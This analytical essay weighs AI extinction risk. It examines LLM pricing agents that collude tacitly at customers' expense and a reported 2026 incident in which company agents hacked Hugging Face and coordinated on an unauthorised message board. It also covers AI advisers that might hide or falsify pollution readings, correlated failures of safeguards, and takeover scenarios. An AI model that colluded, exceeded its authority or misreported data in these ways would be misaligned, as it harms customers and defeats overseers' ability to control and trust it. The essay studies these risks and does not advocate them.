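AI systems sometimes cooperate when they should compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had AI agents set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. On their own, the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went.

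Fish and colleagues found that AI systems kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Suppose two shops pay $6 for an item and split 100 customers a week equally. If both charge $10, each earns $200 a week. One shop could charge $9, win all the customers and earn $300, but if the other matches it the following week, each will earn $150 a week from then on. A system that plans ahead leaves its price at $10 without discussing it with its rival.

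*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports another form of collusion, in which agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Older pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Companies are more likely to use language models because they can work in many markets from written instructions.

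Christiano asked Critch for a concrete example of producers who cooperate with one another better than their host societies do. Price-fixing comes close, because the sellers' agents cooperate at customers' expense, but the extra profit still goes to the sellers' shareholders.

Agents that can keep prices high without an agreement might also be able to keep pollution low if their owners wanted that. This would be harder because a rival's price is usually public, while a company may have to test river water to find out what its rival has dumped. Critch expected automated companies to agree on simple aims but not on complicated ones, and the pricing results are consistent with the first half of his prediction.

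### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Some of the strongest evidence about alignment in 2026 came from AI companies' own agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and two staff from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, then investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

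These agents cooperated with one another but disobeyed OpenAI. This fits Christiano's view that misalignment is the main danger better than it fits Critch's account of obedient systems that cannot reach a deal. It also gives some support to Critch's fear that automated systems will work together more effectively than people can supervise them. But all the agents belonged to one company, so the attack is not evidence about whether systems with rival owners could agree to protect a river.

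The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Incidents like these don't show how often agents misbehave, because companies run huge numbers of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also being tested on their hacking skills, and a system that manages a brickworks would have less reason to break into anything. The incidents are still a problem for the sceptics. Shulman's argument requires AI advisers that will not blatantly lie about a coming catastrophe, and an agent that exceeds its authority in a test might still answer a question about farmland honestly. But Roger's argument requires AI systems not to tamper with measurements,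 and agents that attack another company for the sake of a test may be willing to tamper with measurements too.

### From short tests to years in charge

An AI system that ran a company would have to behave well for far longer than any of these experiments lasted. The fishery ran for 12 simulated months, the information-sharing test for 20 rounds and Anthropic's market for a week. If a system had a 1 per cent chance each month of seriously exceeding its authority, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10 years. Its owners could survive that if they noticed in time and could replace the system.

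The simulated agents had no owners who could do this, so nobody stepped in after the second month to save the fish. A board could replace its AI chief executive after a bad year, and it would usually have time to, because an underground water supply usually takes years to run dry. In that respect the experiments make collapse look more likely than it would be. They also make cooperation look easier, because every agent in the fishery learned exactly what the others had caught. Companies would have to find out who was draining the water, and some would try to hide how much they were taking.

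The fishery and the information-sharing test also mostly used copies of a single model in each group. Real companies might do the same, because only a few developers make the most capable systems. Suppose ten factories share a river, and each has a 5 per cent chance of using an AI system that hides the factory's pollution. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten hide it is about one in 10 trillion, so at least one would almost certainly report the damage. If the factories all use the same model, the chance is 5 per cent, because all ten systems would share the flaw. A government that inspected the river with the same model might also miss the pollution, so it would be safer using inspectors that don't rely on that model.

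## What has to be true for everyone to die

A production web could kill billions of people without ending the species. If 99.9 per cent of today's eight billion people died, about eight million would be left. Even a tiny group can recover if it has land and water. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with 18 Polynesians, and by 1856 the island had nearly 200 people.

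*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction from two other permanent disasters. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they may live comfortably but can never regain influence over where civilisation is heading. It is harder to argue that everyone would die than to argue for either of these outcomes, because people live in many different places and conditions, and anyone who claims this has to explain why none of them would manage to adapt.

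Writers on AI catastrophes often blur this difference. Critch and Tsimerman count the killing of "almost all" humans as omnicide and leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Only one of their five stories, in which AI systems deliberately exterminate people, clearly leaves nobody alive. They introduce the machine-economy story as one in which all humans die, but in its last sentence only "most remaining humans" die.

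### Five assumptions

A side-effect extinction caused by the production web depends on five assumptions:

1. An automated economy can keep itself going without people.
2. AI defenders are absent, wrong or ignored.
3. Owners, courts and voters can no longer redirect the economy.
4. Industry on Earth grows beyond what people can survive, although it could have expanded elsewhere.
5. Nobody with resources keeps even a small population alive.

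Christiano and Shulman accept that an economy could run without people. One of Critch's readers was more doubtful, because Critch assumes that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to being served by machines. The best evidence for self-sufficiency would be a group of mines, smelters, power stations and chip factories that ran for several years without human staff and built their own replacements. Highly automated plants that kept needing human repair crews would be evidence against it. Extinction doesn't strictly require self-sufficiency, since pollution could keep killing people after the factories broke down.

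Shulman, Greenblatt and Roger expect AI defenders to warn people in time. Researchers could test this by putting AI systems in charge of simulated companies that are damaging a water supply and asking them about the water. If the systems reported the damage even when this cost their companies money, that would support the three sceptics. If they falsified the readings, that would support Critch. The best guide to whether leaders would listen is how often they act on warnings when acting is expensive and the damage is not yet obvious.

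The sceptics also expect people to keep enough control to change course. Davidson relies mainly on owners to do this, and Arbel and colleagues rely on courts and taxes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would also organise against an economy that was harming them. He examines two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects people to judge for themselves what AI is doing to them and to build movements for and against it, perhaps long before the most advanced systems arrive. He calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of such systems alone a "social singularity".

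The votes against data centres in November 2026 fit Jedlička's prediction. But opponents can organise and still lose, and he thinks the conflict could be among the most serious disruptions. A better test of human control would be a court order to close an automated plant that a large city depended on. If the plant closed within days and the city still had food and power, that would show people could still redirect that part of the economy. If officials kept postponing the closure because the city couldn't do without the plant, Critch's fear would look much more realistic.

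Christiano argues that industry would not have to ruin the Earth, because keeping it habitable would cost little. Shulman expects much of industry to move into space. The main things to measure are the heat that industry releases, the area of farmland and the supply of fresh water. If all three stayed at safe levels while industry grew a hundredfold, that would be strong evidence against the ending of Critch's story.

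Oxygen depletion, which Critch also mentions, is a much less likely cause of death. Burning fossil fuels uses up about 37 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, and the atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes. At that rate, it would take more than 10,000 years to use up a third. People in La Paz, Bolivia, already get about a third less oxygen in each breath than people at sea level. An industry that burned fuel 100 times as fast could use up a third in about a century, but it would run out of fossil fuel first, and its heat would become dangerous much sooner.

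The last assumption is that nobody maintains a refuge. Greenblatt disputes this even for misaligned AI, and owners who want to live would have a reason to build one. It is less certain that a refuge would work. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of farms and miniature ecosystems in Arizona. Within 16 months, oxygen had fallen from about 21 to 14.5 per cent of the air, mainly because soil microbes were using it up, and the operators had to pump in more. Owners with advanced AI could probably do better, but their habitats would have to work for generations. If a community lived in one for decades without outside supplies, that would be good evidence that humanity could survive a ruined Earth.

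### Three versions of the story

These assumptions could become true in different ways. In one version of the story, misalignment is widespread and the systems that run the economy don't serve their owners. In another, every system is intent-aligned, but the owners and governments fail to reach a deal. In the version Critch emphasised in 2024, the systems obey people who accept human extinction.

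| What has to happen | Widespread misalignment | Aligned AI, failed bargaining | Rulers who accept extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy runs without people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings fail | Advisers lie or stay silent | Leaders believe the warnings but wait for one another | Leaders believe the warnings and carry on |
| Nobody redirects the economy | AI systems ignore orders | Each owner controls only her own companies | Those who object have too little power |
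| Industry ruins the Earth | AI systems gain by using the land and water | No owner will slow down first | Rulers let industry keep growing |
| Nobody keeps a refuge | No AI system with enough resources spares anyone | Every refuge fails | Those who object can't build or defend one |

Refuges weaken the failed-bargaining version more than the other versions, because an owner can build a sealed habitat without her rivals' agreement. A bargaining failure could kill nearly everyone outside the refuges, but it would cause extinction only if the refuges also broke down or rivals destroyed them.

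Critch's story about accepting rulers has a similar problem. A majority of them could let the Earth become uninhabitable, but a single ruler who changed her mind could still save a few thousand people. For everyone to die, all the rulers would have to agree to it, or those who agreed would have to stop the others from saving anyone. Critch partly avoids this problem because he expects the rulers to eventually lose control too, perhaps through carelessness. But his story then also depends on AI systems that don't protect them.

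Extinction through widespread misalignment requires the fewest separate failures, because one flaw can stop the warnings, keep owners' orders from being carried out and leave any refuge unmaintained. But the flaw has to affect almost every powerful system. If one well-resourced system still served its owner, it could protect her and a small community, provided the others didn't attack them.

### Why war is a different route

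A war between blocs could kill everyone even if most of these assumptions were false. It would require only weapons that could reach everybody, and leaders or machines that used them. Industry wouldn't have to outgrow the Earth or run without people.

In Critch and Tsimerman's war story, automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and treat one another as expendable. Leaders show their toughness by programming "red lines" into fleets of drones, which attack as soon as a rival crosses one. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the drones keep fighting as the people on both sides die. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional omnicide even if the leaders meant to kill only some of the victims. They compare it to the legal rule of transferred intent, under which a person who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer.

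War and industrial damage also need different remedies. A limit on industrial heat wouldn't stop a drone from firing, and requiring human approval for every attack wouldn't protect farmland.

One danger can still lead to the other. Countries might fight over the last good farmland, or people might start a war by attacking factories that were poisoning them. A war could also destroy so many factories that the industrial damage stopped. Anyone estimating the total risk has to decide where to count such mixed cases to avoid counting them twice.

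### Multiplying the assumptions

A forecaster could give each assumption a probability, given that all the earlier ones are true, and multiply the five numbers. The table does this for two sets of probabilities, which are invented to illustrate the method and don't estimate the real danger.

| Assumption | Sceptical forecaster | Running product | Worried forecaster | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
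| The economy runs without people | 0.5 | 50% | 0.9 | 90% |
| AI defenders fail | 0.2 | 10% | 0.8 | 72% |
| Nobody redirects the economy | 0.3 | 3% | 0.8 | 58% |
| Industry on Earth passes the limit | 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.8 | 46% |
| Nobody keeps a refuge | 0.5 | 0.45% | 0.9 | 41% |

The sceptic's result is one in 220 and the worried forecaster's is two in five, about 90 times as high, although none of her probabilities is more than four times the sceptic's. Several moderate disagreements can therefore produce very different results.

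A long list of steps can also make a disaster look too unlikely. A forecaster who gives every step a 90 per cent chance gets an overall chance of 59 per cent for five steps but only 35 per cent for ten. If the extra steps merely split up the original five, the danger hasn't changed, and the forecaster should have given the smaller steps higher probabilities.

A list can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accounts for this by adding the probabilities of two routes, both beginning with the arrival of transformative AI and an AI takeover. A full estimate for the production web would likewise add the probabilities of the three versions of the story, counting any overlap only once. If widespread misalignment led to extinction with a probability of 3 per cent, failed bargaining 0.5 per cent and accepting rulers 1 per cent, the total without overlap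 would be 4.5 per cent.

The estimate can also be too high. A detailed story makes each step easier to imagine, so readers may give the steps probabilities that are too high. The list may also omit something that would have stopped the disaster. For example, an automated economy might fail after a few years because its systems all depended on one faulty chip design.

### When one cause makes several safeguards fail

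The most serious mistake is to treat the assumptions as independent, because a single flaw could defeat several safeguards at once, as with the ten factories that all used one AI model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about alignment research. It compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, to find out how much their failures overlap.

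Suppose an automated economy already exists, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nearly all AI systems have a flaw that makes them hide damage from people. If they have the flaw, each of the other four assumptions has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance.

Averaged over both cases, each assumption has an 18 per cent chance of being true. The chance of extinction is about 6.6 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the systems share the flaw. A forecaster who multiplied the averages would get about 0.1 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than 60.

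The forecaster can avoid this mistake by updating after each step. If AI defenders fail, the chance that the systems share the flaw rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that people also lose control rises from 18 to 50 per cent. If people do lose control, the chance of the shared flaw rises to 90 per cent, and the remaining two failures become very likely.

Shared causes can also make people safer. If governments, companies and inspectors all used the same reliable AI model, warnings would probably be accurate everywhere, and machines would probably carry out court orders. Safeguards that share a model would mostly work together or fail together, so outcomes would tend towards the extremes.

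### Would people fight back?

In response to Greenblatt's notes on how many people would die in an AI takeover, John Clark Levin argued that a superintelligent AI would probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone.

His main reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw that industry was about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For industry to kill people without a fight, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to disempower them harmlessly, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

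Levin also compares society to a hospital system in a pandemic. Hospitals greatly reduce deaths while they have enough beds and drugs, but when they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. Armies, power grids and supply chains protect people similarly, and he expects a hostile AI either to fail against them or to overcome them completely. He says airliner accidents follow a similar pattern: most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

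Levin also objects to Greenblatt's calculations because they treat AI as weighing how much it would lose by sparing people. He argues that when AI systems defy people today, they usually do so because they have slipped into a hallucinating, irrational or openly malicious state. A system like that might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, at 29 per cent. He gave an 8 per cent chance to it killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance to it killing fewer than 1 per cent. He expected about 89 per cent of people to die if AI took over, which follows if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the second. The 29 per cent is not a pure extinction estimate, because it includes cases where a few people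 survive.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that humanity would let the Earth become uninhabitable without resisting. It also implies that an uprising could lower the risk of extinction by stopping the damage early, or raise it by giving the machines a reason to kill people.

But Levin is describing a fight with a hostile superintelligence, and the production web could harm people much less evenly. A food shortage, for example, kills the poor first. About a million of Ireland's eight and a half million people died in the famine that began in 1845, and the country kept exporting food throughout.

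Resistance can also end in a stalemate. In January 1993, about 300,000 Ogoni people marched against the oil industry, and Shell stopped producing oil in their region that year. Nigeria's military government hanged nine Ogoni activists in 1995, and the pollution remained. The protesters didn't save their land, but they also didn't provoke the extermination of their people. Intermediate outcomes like this therefore seem much more likely in a production web than in the takeovers Levin had in mind.

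### What Critch's numbers measure

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against past cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is also no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some people count only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

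Critch's figures are unusually clear about extinction, but between 2021 and 2024 he changed which events he was estimating. The later figures refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can.

| Year of estimate | Event | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Two or more cultures race to the bottom on control and safety until everyone dies | At least 10% | This century |
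| 2021 | A single actor takes over the world | At most about 3% | Not stated |
| 2024 | People lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out | 35% | 28 points of this by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| 2024 | People gradually hand control to AGI and die out | A further 50% | 40 points of this between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |

The last two rows give the timings for when extinction would become unavoidable, and then for when the last people would die. The 35 per cent is not simply an update of the 3 per cent, because a single actor could take over the world without killing everyone, and people could lose control of an AGI system without any single actor taking over. The two figures for gradual loss of control are closer in meaning, but in 2021 Critch specified an involuntary extinction, and by 2024 he expected a small but powerful minority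 to accept it.

A reader asked in 2024 whether Critch's two later figures overlapped, since technology powerful enough to replace every human industry might first kill people in some quicker way. Critch replied in the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that they did not. The 35 per cent includes cases where people lose control of an AGI system and industry then kills them. The 50 per cent covers only cases without an earlier loss of control, so the total is 85 per cent. He agreed that an extinction completed by 2035 would most likely come from an early loss of control.

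Because the figures don't overlap, Critch gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of AGI, and a 50 per cent chance of surviving it but gradually dying out afterwards. So if humanity survives the arrival, its chance of gradually dying out is about 77 per cent. For the five assumptions to multiply to 77 per cent, their average probability would have to be about 95 per cent. To get the 10 per cent figure from 2021, the average would be about 63 per cent.

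However, both 2024 figures include more than the production web's side effects. The 2024 post lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as ways the gradual process could kill people, so the 50 per cent includes some wars. The 35 per cent includes cases where misaligned AI ruins the Earth through industry, which is close to how Christiano read the original story. Critch did not say how much of each figure these cases make up.

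Christiano has become more worried about misalignment. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He warned that "most people could die", which is not a prediction of extinction. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".
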